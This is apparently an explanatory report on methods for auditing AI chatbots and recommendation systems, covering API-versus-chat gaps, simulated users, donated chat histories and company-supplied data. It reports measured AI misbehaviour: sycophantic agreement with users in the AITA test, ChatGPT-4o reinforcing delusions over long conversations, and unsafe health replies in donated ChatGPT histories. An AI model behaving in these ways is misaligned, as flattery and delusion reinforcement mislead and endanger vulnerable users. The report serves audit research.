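The systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Each of the seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. Among the 63 pairings of a system with a benchmark, scores were significantly higher through the API in 40 and through the chat interface in two. Both of those two involved GPT 5.3 Instant, which relied less on stereotypes and chose better endings in the chat interface.

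The chat interface was also less consistent. Test–retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in chat.

The AITA benchmark accounts for much of the accuracy gap. Without it, the average gap across the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each pair contains a post in which the forum's readers sided with the author and a rewritten version in which the author is at fault. A model that clears the author both times is agreeing with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in chat, the largest gap in the study. An auditor who tested Haiku only through the API would have measured about half as much sycophancy as in the chat product.

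GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in chat; guessing would score 50%. Its test–retest agreement was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in chat. The gap in scores varied more from run to run than any other in the study. This would be consistent with the product changing between runs, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues liken the gap between API and chat results to "downgrading a full model version". GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in chat than through the API, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both tested through the API, differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. The comparison is useful only as a measure of the gap's size and is otherwise a little misleading, because the newer Instant model scored *lower* on eight of the nine benchmarks.

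The systems' ranking also changed between the API and chat. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.96 for expert facts, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.07 for math, where all seven API scores fell between 97.9% and 99.1%. Systems that close together would probably change order even if someone repeated the API test, so 0.52 overstates how much the interface itself changes the ranking. Some reversals could still mislead a buyer. On the stereotype test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in chat (90.8% to 93.9%).

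### Attempts to make the API behave like the chatbot

If auditors could imitate the chatbot through the API, they would hardly need the chat page. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The researchers first added circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests for five of the systems. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chat interface but didn't close the accuracy gap. The paper reports that the average gap, ignoring direction, shrank by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points, but its figures for the 45 individual pairings average to a slight increase, from 3.8 to 4.2 points.

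In some cases, adding a copy of the chat product's instructions to the API made its results less like those in chat. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on HellaSwag in chat and 88.3% through the plain API, but only 63.0% through the API with the copied instructions. On the sycophancy test, the copied instructions moved Gemini's faster setting closer to its chat score of 66.8% but overshot it, lowering the API score from 85.8% to 55.9%. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so these results don't prove that the real instructions have no effect.

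The team then varied the randomness settings and the amount of reasoning for four models. Changing the randomness made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing the reasoning budget made a significant difference in one of eight, where GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points. However, the team ran these tests only on HellaSwag and BBQ, where the gaps were already small, so the results provide little evidence about the 19-point drop on WinoGrande. In the version comparison, GPT 5.4 with its reasoning switched off still scored 85.4% on WinoGrande through the API, ten points above the "Thinking" version in chat, so a cut in reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

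### Possibly two different models

The Stanford study's most important limitation is that ChatGPT and the API may not have run the same model. Companies save many versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and generally don't disclose which one produced a given reply. If OpenAI used different checkpoints for ChatGPT and the API, part of the gap in results would come from differences between the models rather than from the layers around them.

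This matters to anyone trying to explain or fix the gap, but less to an auditor deciding whether API scores apply to the chatbot, because they don't in either case.

The chat side of the comparison also differed somewhat from the product most people know. The accounts were on paid plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise, which is for businesses. Memory, search and other tools were off, and the questions were mostly exam questions. With those tools on, the gap could be larger or smaller. The descriptions of the method also conflict. The main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes the stereotype questions as following one another with conversation history. A rerun with separate requests gave nearly the same chat scores for the two systems tested, so this probably had little effect on the results.

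### Is the chat window more heavily moderated?

Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether companies filter their chatbots more strictly than their APIs. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and subjects such as crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the chatbot and the API. Two of the researchers, working together, judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or hedged. The team also used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the same pairs separately.

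| Judge | Gemini: chat stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: chat stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| The two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that chat interfaces are consistently more restrictive than developer interfaces. The judgments by GPT-4o, Claude and humans all lean that way, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. If the two interfaces were equally strict, chance would produce splits at least as uneven as GPT-4o's about 12% of the time for Gemini and 47% for ChatGPT. The human splits are smaller still. Only Claude's judgments show a clear difference, and they matched the human ones on only 14% of ChatGPT's replies.

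A fourth judge, a small classifier trained to spot censored text, marked 86% of ChatGPT's chat replies as moderated, against 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, it marked more of the API replies, 89% against 78%. The opening instruction was also sent as a system prompt through the API but as part of the user's message in chat.

Reply length, which is easier to measure than moderation, differed clearly between the API and the chat window. Gemini's API replies were 34% longer than its chat replies, while ChatGPT's chat replies were about twice as long as its API replies. The study is therefore good evidence that the API and the chat window produce different text, but only modest evidence that companies censor chat replies more.

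### Conversations that feed delusions

Kirgis and colleagues compared the developer interface with the product in 20-turn conversations about delusions. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to unusual ideas. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories about vaccines and the thoughts of someone who might be entering a manic episode.

They ran every opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the chat window and through API versions OpenAI provides to match ChatGPT. Two research assistants rated the strength of each harmful or helpful behavior, such as flattery or disagreement, from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn.

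| Behavior | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to outside help (part of "helpful") | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the chat window, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, although with 14 conversations per condition those differences could be chance.

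An auditor using only the API would have correctly concluded that ChatGPT-5 was safer than ChatGPT-4o but overestimated the improvement. Harmful behavior fell by a factor of about 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in chat.

The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. ChatGPT-4o showed more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API from the start, but after about 15 turns the results from the two routes were much the same. A five-turn test would have exaggerated the difference.

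The team can't say what caused any of this. One possible cause is a feature OpenAI announced in 2025 that may switch users in sensitive conversations to a different model. There is no sign that it operates in the API. The research assistants also often disagreed about how to score individual turns (correlation of 0.41), but the main results held whichever grader the team used.

### The gap has no fixed direction

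Other studies confirm that auditors can't predict whether a model will look worse through the API or on the web. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* scored models on their acceptance of a pseudoscientific claim, with higher scores meaning more acceptance. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored eight or nine points higher on the web in two successive rounds.

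*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the chatbot interface, and found less hostility through the API. The paper describes this as the opposite of what one might expect, since chatbots would seem to need stronger restrictions.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences in sycophancy between the API and web versions of models. These persisted when the researchers changed the API's sampling settings and largely reappeared when they repeated the web tests. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, the difference in moral sycophancy was reversed. The study suggests that companies' efforts to make chatbots warmer may also make them more sycophantic, but its design couldn't isolate a cause.

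### The dispute over the midterm voting test

The argument became public in November 2026, when NPR published McQue's report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), about the test that Dewey Square Group had run for Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Across all seven products, 5.9% of the October answers on voting logistics had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

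Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the API is plausible. In October, the company announced that it would add official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, to the Claude chatbot, as The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. ChatGPT had a similar feature by October 20, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A plain API request would probably miss such features, as would a web test run before they were added.

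Even if safeguards were off in the developer interface, the product may not have done better. In the Stanford study, the three Claude models scored between 2.5 and 5.7 points lower in chat than through the developer interface on expert factual questions. That study had web search switched off, so it is a poor guide to questions about this year's registration deadlines.

The nonprofit replied that an internal check found Claude's API and web answers comparable. This is the right comparison to make, but how much it shows depends on the size of the check. Suppose the true error rate were about one in three through the API and ten percentage points lower on the web. An auditor who asked different questions on each route would need more than 300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditor asked the same questions on both routes, and the routes disagreed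 on a fifth of them, about 150 questions would be enough. A check of only 30 matched questions would be very weak evidence that the routes are comparable. Outsiders could judge the claim if they had the matched answers, their dates and a record of whether search was on.

Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that a tool for testing AI answers to voters sent its questions through APIs, and that Claude's answers varied with the route used. For *AI and Elections*, States United instead tested consumer products, collecting 402 responses about three states from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026. Some responses came through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing, which has no equivalent in a plain API request. The sample is small, however, for a comparison across three states and three test conditions.

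### What an API audit can support

An API audit can show how a named model answered a fixed set of prompts, with known settings, on known dates. It's also a sensible starting point for auditing software that other businesses build on the API, if the auditor can add the instructions those businesses use.

An API test can reveal a weakness worth looking for in the chatbot. If a model recommends a dangerous dose through the API, auditors should ask the chatbot the same question. The chatbot may have a filter that catches the answer, so the API result alone doesn't show that patients receive it. An API test that finds no problem doesn't show that patients are safe either, as Claude Haiku's sycophancy scores illustrate.

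Large differences between models may carry over to the products, as they did for expert facts. But an API audit can't reliably rank chatbots that perform similarly, establish how often they fail for their users, or assess safeguards that exist only in the product. Such tests also can't show how many people encounter a problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of conversations in a week's sample concerned elections or voting, a figure only the company could have produced.

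An auditor can estimate the chatbot's failure rate by combining API tests with a smaller set of manual tests. Suppose a team asks 5,000 health questions through the API and finds a 20% failure rate. It then picks 150 of the questions at random and types them into the chatbot by hand, which avoids the ban on scripts. On those 150, the chatbot fails 28% of the time and the API 22%. Adding the six-point difference to the API's overall 20% gives an estimate of 26% for the chatbot.

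The API data helps more when the API and chat answers agree more often. The 150 chat answers alone give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Adding the 5,000 API answers reduces it to about five points if the two sets disagree on 10% of the matched questions, but barely reduces it if they disagree on 20%.

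## What do simulated users and donated data measure, and what do they miss?

With simulated users, an auditor can change one trait and see how the product's treatment of the user changes, but the invented user may be unlike any real customer. Donated data records how the product treated real people, but only those who chose to donate, and nobody can rerun their conversations with one trait changed. Auditors can also pay real users to type in set questions, which costs more per answer.

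These methods matter because many products adapt to the person using them, so a chatbot may give bad advice more often to some users than to others. The Stanford comparison by Wang and colleagues switched off memory and chat history, so it tested a version of the product that many people don't use. According to the survey *Systematic review*, most studies of YouTube's recommendations also ignored personalization, and only two recent ones followed real users through a browser plug-in.

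### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Researchers developed much of the sock-puppet method on YouTube, mainly because its API used to offer functions that made such studies easy. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the API no longer offers them. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), each puppet was an automated browser that watched videos of one political leaning. The researchers then recorded YouTube's recommendations on the puppet's homepage and in the trail of "up next" videos.

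An auditor can use sock puppets (simulated users) without the platform's cooperation, although some recommendation systems may detect them and behave differently, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

Studies using simulated users have produced conflicting findings about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* describes simulated users that followed "up next" recommendations. Following them made right-leaning users more likely to keep seeing videos that matched their politics, but had no such effect on left-leaning ones. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reported a leftward lean, using 360 bots, each with its own account and phone number. The researchers registered every bot as a man between 30 and 40, so the study couldn't detect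 whether YouTube treated women or teenagers differently.

A bot that always clicks the top recommendation also has no tastes of its own. It shows where YouTube's recommendations lead a completely passive viewer, but not the counterfactual, which is what a real viewer would have watched without those recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built the comparison from real viewing histories. From a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had tracked, they chose 125 histories, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos the real person had watched, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed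 YouTube's recommendations, one taking the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person's choices. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage for longer. Researchers running an ordinary sock-puppet study might have recorded partisan recommendations and blamed YouTube, without seeing that the viewer's own choices were even more partisan.

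The paper concludes that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. This goes a little too far, because the real viewers had been choosing from pages that YouTube arranged, so their histories reflect past recommendations as well as preferences. The experiment shows that blindly following YouTube's recommendations from that point on would have moderated their viewing, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

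The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel didn't cover viewing on phones. No one could test the system YouTube used before it changed its recommendations in 2019, when the loudest complaints about radicalization began.

### How design choices change the findings

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) changed one design choice at a time. Its simulated users watched 32 training videos, then a "seed" video, and then followed the recommendations for ten steps.

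Switching the seed between a fringe video and a popular one changed the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million, beyond the normal variation between runs. Switching all 32 training videos changed it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. If an auditor spends days training a puppet but picks the seed casually, the results may mostly reflect the choice of seed.

The results also depend on how many recommendations the puppet follows. Videos recommended at the first step averaged 13.7 million views, compared with 6 million at the tenth. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether YouTube pushes people toward popular videos or niche ones, and an auditor could find some support for either view by choosing where to stop.

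Giving each puppet its own account may be the most expensive choice, since YouTube can demand a working phone number. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logged-in puppets and ones that YouTube could recognize only by browser cookies, and recommended using cookies to save money. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in their tests that recommendations tracked the viewing history differently when puppets were logged out, so they created more than 150 accounts. The advice to use cookies rests on four sets of recommendations per condition, all from puppets trained on popular videos, which is too little evidence to show that the two kinds of puppet are interchangeable.

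Even a careful audit's findings can go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits, partly because the original code was incomplete or no longer online. The earlier audits found that following a creator affected recommendations most, while the new one found that watching a video for longer did. TikTok may have changed, but the follows missing from its records could also explain part of the difference.

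The choice of measure could also change how much location appeared to matter. When the team measured the exact share of hashtags that videos had in common, feeds from most other countries were about a tenth as similar as those of American control accounts. When a single shared hashtag counted as a match, the figures were about 65% for the foreign feeds and 80% to 90% for the American ones. Location mattered under both measures, but the gap was much larger under the first.

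### Simulating someone who talks

A puppet that tests a chatbot has to hold a conversation, rather than just watch and click as it would on YouTube. Recent audits often use another AI model as the simulated user, which can react to each reply.

The long conversations in the delusion study by Kirgis and colleagues revealed a difference in timing that a list of single questions would have missed. Human graders found that, in the chat window, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often over the whole conversation. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked as early as the fourth of 20 turns, and someone who gets worse during a long conversation may need the referral later.

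*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) automates the whole exchange. One AI model plays a user with mental health problems, the chatbot's model replies, and a third model rates the conversation. The researchers also had a model rewrite the user's messages in a calmer tone, keeping the same person and style. Comparing the replies helps show whether the user's tone caused the chatbot's behavior. Running this experiment on a real person in crisis would be unethical. However, the audit ran through an API rather than in the products that people in crisis use.

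A patient simulated by an AI model may not behave like a real one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) defines its simulated users from survey data instead of letting a model make them up. It also argues that the model's remaining biases cancel out when the same simulated user goes through two conditions. They do if the bias is the same in both. For example, if the model clicks on sensational posts ten percentage points too often in both feeds, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. But if it overclicks by ten points in one feed and four in the other, a false effect of six points remains.

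AI models can also be bad at predicting what people want. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four models to predict which outputs of a personalized research assistant its real users had liked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. The models were judging outputs rather than imitating users, but the result is a reason to check simulated users against real ones.

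### Records from real users

In a data donation, people give researchers a record of what a product showed them, sometimes through a browser extension. Mozilla's RegretsReporter extension let YouTube users report videos they wished they hadn't watched. In 2021 Mozilla published an analysis of 3,362 reports, about 71% of which concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. But people chose whether to install the extension and which videos to report, so the reports don't measure how often viewers in general regret what they watch.

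A browser extension can also record items that users never clicked on. The think tank interface used YouTube data from DataSkop, a 2021 data donation project that AlgorithmWatch coordinated, and found considerable differences between parts of the site. Auditing only YouTube's search engine would therefore reveal little about its recommendations. Extensions are legally vulnerable because companies can call them automated collection, as Facebook did before it closed the NYU researchers' accounts.

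Chatbot users can avoid that problem by downloading their history. ChatGPT has an export button, and Article 15(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who had used this right. The files include every conversation, with its time and the model that replied, and may also contain the user's phone number and uploaded pictures. Participants had to share only the conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same collection to study what ChatGPT stores in its memory, which a tester with a new account could hardly do.

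WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They used a separate web app rather than ChatGPT itself, and the records identify them only by a hashed IP address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, unexplained spikes in the later data and based its main analysis on conversations before September 2024.

### What donated health conversations revealed

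*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the largest donation study of chatbot safety discussed here. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

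The researchers then scored some conversations again, this time also giving the judge a profile of the user's illnesses, habits and circumstances, drawn from that person's earlier conversations. They could do this only for the 5,657 conversations where the user had a useful history.

| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, those with a history, judged without it | The same conversations, judged with it |
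|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that looked safe without the profile became high-risk with it. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Advice to lift heavy weights is reasonable for most adults but dangerous for someone who said last month that they had just had surgery. An auditor who starts every test in a new chat can't find this kind of failure.

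The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The profile contains what ChatGPT *could* have known, which may be more than it used. The judge's instructions also changed between the two rounds, and a judge told to consider a user's vulnerabilities may simply become stricter. No doctor checked the scores. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, but people who look for faults in health advice often find them. That check did not cover dangerous replies that the judge missed.

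The records also don't show how a different model would have answered the same questions. The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and the pattern held after adjustment for country and type of question. Newer models may be less safe, but people may also have begun to trust ChatGPT with harder problems. The paper suggests that newer models may also keep conversations going for longer, which alone could raise the rate because a single bad reply makes a conversation high-risk. If every reply had a 5% chance of being bad, 23% of five-reply conversations would be high-risk, and 40% of ten-reply ones. To find out whether the models got worse, an auditor would have to put the same questions to each of them.

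### People who never agreed to take part

In the donation study, 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a child or other dependent. One of the dangerous replies advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to it. That conversation is important evidence, but it also contains part of the infant's medical history.

The researchers reduced the risk by removing names and email addresses on the donor's own computer before the upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations, describes replacing such details with labels like "[PERSON]". A conversation without these details still isn't anonymous if it describes a rare illness, a job and a family quarrel. Analysis can also spread the data further. The health study, for example, used models from OpenAI and Google to read the conversations.

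Researchers can at least tell donors plainly how they plan to use the data. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) told participants that the project would examine what AI systems can infer about them. It also collected Indian participants' caste but left it out of that analysis because it was too sensitive. These steps still give no say to the people mentioned in donors' conversations. Collecting only the conversations a study needs is probably the best way to protect them, although this might leave out the history that made the dangerous fitness advice visible.

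### A worked example of self-selection

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users have received a harmful answer, but donors are twice as likely as other users to have received one. A study of 1,000 donors would report about 20%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. A study of 10,000 donors would reduce the margin to 0.8 points, but its estimate would still be about twice the true rate.

More exactly, if donors make up a share *s* of all users, the estimate is 2/(1 + *s*) times the true rate. Even if one user in a hundred donated, which would be an extraordinarily high response rate, the estimate would be 1.98 times the true rate.

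Whether the auditor can repair this depends on why donors differ. Perhaps they just use the chatbot more, which gives them more chances to meet a bad answer:

| | Share of all users | Share of donors | Have met a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Occasional users | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Resulting overall rate | 10% | 20% | |

Reweighting works here. The auditor measures the rate separately for frequent and occasional users, then weights each rate by that group's share of all users: 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. To do this, the auditor must know that a quarter of all users are frequent users, and may have to get that figure from the company or a good national survey.

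Now suppose that people donate *because* they met a harmful answer and want somebody to look at it. Donors could then match the population perfectly in age, gender and frequency of use and still show a 20% rate in every group. Reweighting would change nothing. The auditor would need to know how much more likely harmed users are to donate. If they are *k* times as likely as unharmed users, and the rate among donors is *p*, then

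true rate = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

Suppose 20% of donors received harmful answers. If harmed users are 2.25 times as likely to donate as other users, the true rate among all users is 10%. If they are three times as likely, it is 7.7%, and if embarrassment makes them half as likely, it is 33%. An auditor can't tell from the donated data which ratio is right. The auditor can publish the whole range of rates, or invite a random sample of users to donate and ask those who refuse one short question about harmful answers, though some will refuse to answer that too.

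Donors may also choose which conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. Removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity left 145. The transcripts didn't show how each companion had been set up, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its behavior came from the platform or from a personality the user had written. Asking for complete histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, gives donors less room to pick conversations. Paying donors through a crowdwork site may also attract fewer people with a grievance, but the crowdworkers in that study were disproportionately young and male in India and Pakistan.

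### Asking real users to type the questions

Crowdsourced audits avoid the ban on scripts and most trouble with bot detection, and they test the system with each person's saved memory and settings. They work best for ordinary questions, because volunteers who send jailbreak prompts risk their own accounts. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), which used real users to look for election misinformation on YouTube, notes that most auditors prefer sock puppets, partly to avoid the cost of recruiting people.

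For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their logged-in accounts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API in "stateless" calls, in which the model had no record of earlier exchanges.

The real users got much more varied answers. When asked to recommend companies, the stateless model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real users' sessions. Answers varied more among real users on all nine questions asking for recommendations. On one multiple-choice medical question, real users' sessions produced all four possible answers. But the researchers had picked questions on which the model already gave inconsistent answers, so such disagreement is probably rarer on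 typical questions.

The design can't establish that personalization caused all of these differences, because the participants' answers came from accounts with histories and through the chat product, while the API answers involved neither. Asking the same questions through a few hundred new accounts would have helped separate the two effects. The cause matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what users receive, and the result is a strong reason not to assume that every user gets the same answer as the API.

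The study also tested three ways to imitate real users through the API: adding random past conversations from WildChat, past conversations relevant to the question, or a short description of an invented user. The description produced the most variety, generally more than real users' sessions had. But variety doesn't establish realism, because simulated users can differ from one another as much as real users do and still get different recommendations from the ones real users get. The best use of the study's data is probably the one the researchers offer it for, which is helping others check their own simulated users.

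Collecting answers through participants is slow. The team stopped at 13 prompts because participants in pilot tests abandoned longer surveys. It paid $12 an hour, so if each person took half an hour, 800 people would have cost $4,800 before fees and supplied 10,400 replies, at about 46 cents each. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 25% one takes 2,232 answers, which would require at least 172 participants at 13 prompts each, and more if one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Participants can also select the wrong model or copy only part of a reply, and the researcher may not find out.

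### Comparing the methods

Auditors could combine these methods by building simulated users from donated histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did for YouTube, and then asking a small group of real users the same questions to check whether the simulation was close. With a chatbot, this would send donors' private conversations back to an AI company, so the donors would have to agree to that specifically.

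The ratings in the table are judgments based on the studies and legal cases covered so far. They assume ordinary questions and no jailbreaks.

| Method | Legal exposure | Realism | Control | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted sock puppets in the product | Breaks most terms; criminal risk usually low unless the company has revoked access | Medium: real product, invented user | High | Medium, limited by accounts and message caps |
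| Bots that replay real histories | The same, plus privacy duties | Fairly high, if the histories are recent | High | Low to medium |
| AI-simulated users through an API | Low | Low: the product's own layers are missing | Very high | High |
| AI-simulated users pasted in by hand | Low to medium, depending on the account details given | Medium | High | Low |
| Donated chat exports | Low under the terms; heavy privacy duties | High for donors, uncertain for everyone else | None over what people asked | High once people agree to donate |
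| Browser extensions | Often breaks bans on automated collection; volunteers share the risk | High for volunteers | Low | Medium |
| Real users typing set questions | Low | Fairly high: real accounts, artificial questions | Medium | Low to medium, limited by pay and patience |

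## Can auditors rely on access and data that the company supplies?

Auditors can rely on company-supplied access and data only as far as they can check them. Companies have given researchers incomplete data, and a company that recognizes an auditor's questions can answer them better than it answers everyone else's. But auditors who refuse the company's help can't test some claims about its AI system.

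### Facebook's missing users

In September 2021, a month after closing the New York University researchers' accounts, Facebook admitted a large error in a dataset it had given to other academics.

That dataset came through Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and university researchers. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily announced that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers summarizing what kinds of people viewed and shared 38 million web links, each of which had been shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. For the United States, however, Facebook had left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users there.

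Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts, as Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*. By then researchers had used the data for two years. Some said they had lost months of work, and one feared that Facebook was deliberately undermining the research. Facebook apologized and blamed a "technical error", according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

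The corrected data gives some reason to believe Facebook, because the error had made the company look worse. In an addendum to their note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis of clicks on links in December 2018. Fake news made up 10% of the clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data.

The true figure was probably lower still. In a separate, representative panel, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Facebook's dataset covers only links with at least 100 public shares, and people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly. When the team applied the same minimum to the panel, the panel's figure also rose to 7%. The 100-share minimum, which Facebook had disclosed, therefore distorted this result more than the error did.

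### What the research APIs leave out

Some platforms now let approved researchers retrieve public posts through research APIs, partly because EU law requires it. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared the data from two of these APIs with what the platforms showed users.

Researchers ran one simulated user on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. Both mostly watched political posts. Over more than 200 hours, software saved every recommended post, more than 4,000 in total, along with the data the platform sent to the browser. The researchers then looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API. They report that about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts were accessible.

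The Instagram figure is out of date because it depends on a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta had relaxed that rule before the researchers ran their API searches in 2025. The table applies each version of the rule to the same posts.

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Instagram posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.5% |
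| 100 | November 2025 | 2.5% |

Most of the missing quarter of TikTok posts had probably disappeared from the platform itself. By March 4, 2025, 23.3% of the recommended posts were no longer online. Only 54% of the political posts were still available, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had reached large audiences. A researcher who collects data a few weeks late may therefore underestimate how much political material users saw, although people also have a fair interest in being able to delete their posts.

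The APIs also return less information about each post. For one Instagram post, Meta's API supplied 100 of the 236 data fields that the browser received. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields appear to cover fact-checking labels or the detection of AI-generated images, but Meta doesn't document them, so it is hard to know how many would be useful. Neither API includes livestreams or Instagram's disappearing "Stories".

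TikTok's API has also omitted material. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues report that they couldn't retrieve videos by at least 1% of creators, some of TikTok's own videos, or almost 10,000 advertisements. The error messages didn't explain why.

An auditor can check for such gaps by independently collecting a random sample of public posts and searching for them in the company's data. If a quarter of all posts are missing, a sample of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing post. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs about 300 posts for a 95% chance. Bekavac and Mayer want EU law to explicitly permit such independent collection.

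### A news feed that changed during the experiment

The company can also change its product while researchers are studying it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who kept Facebook's ordinary ranked feed with a random group whose feed showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, and the two groups' political attitudes didn't differ significantly.

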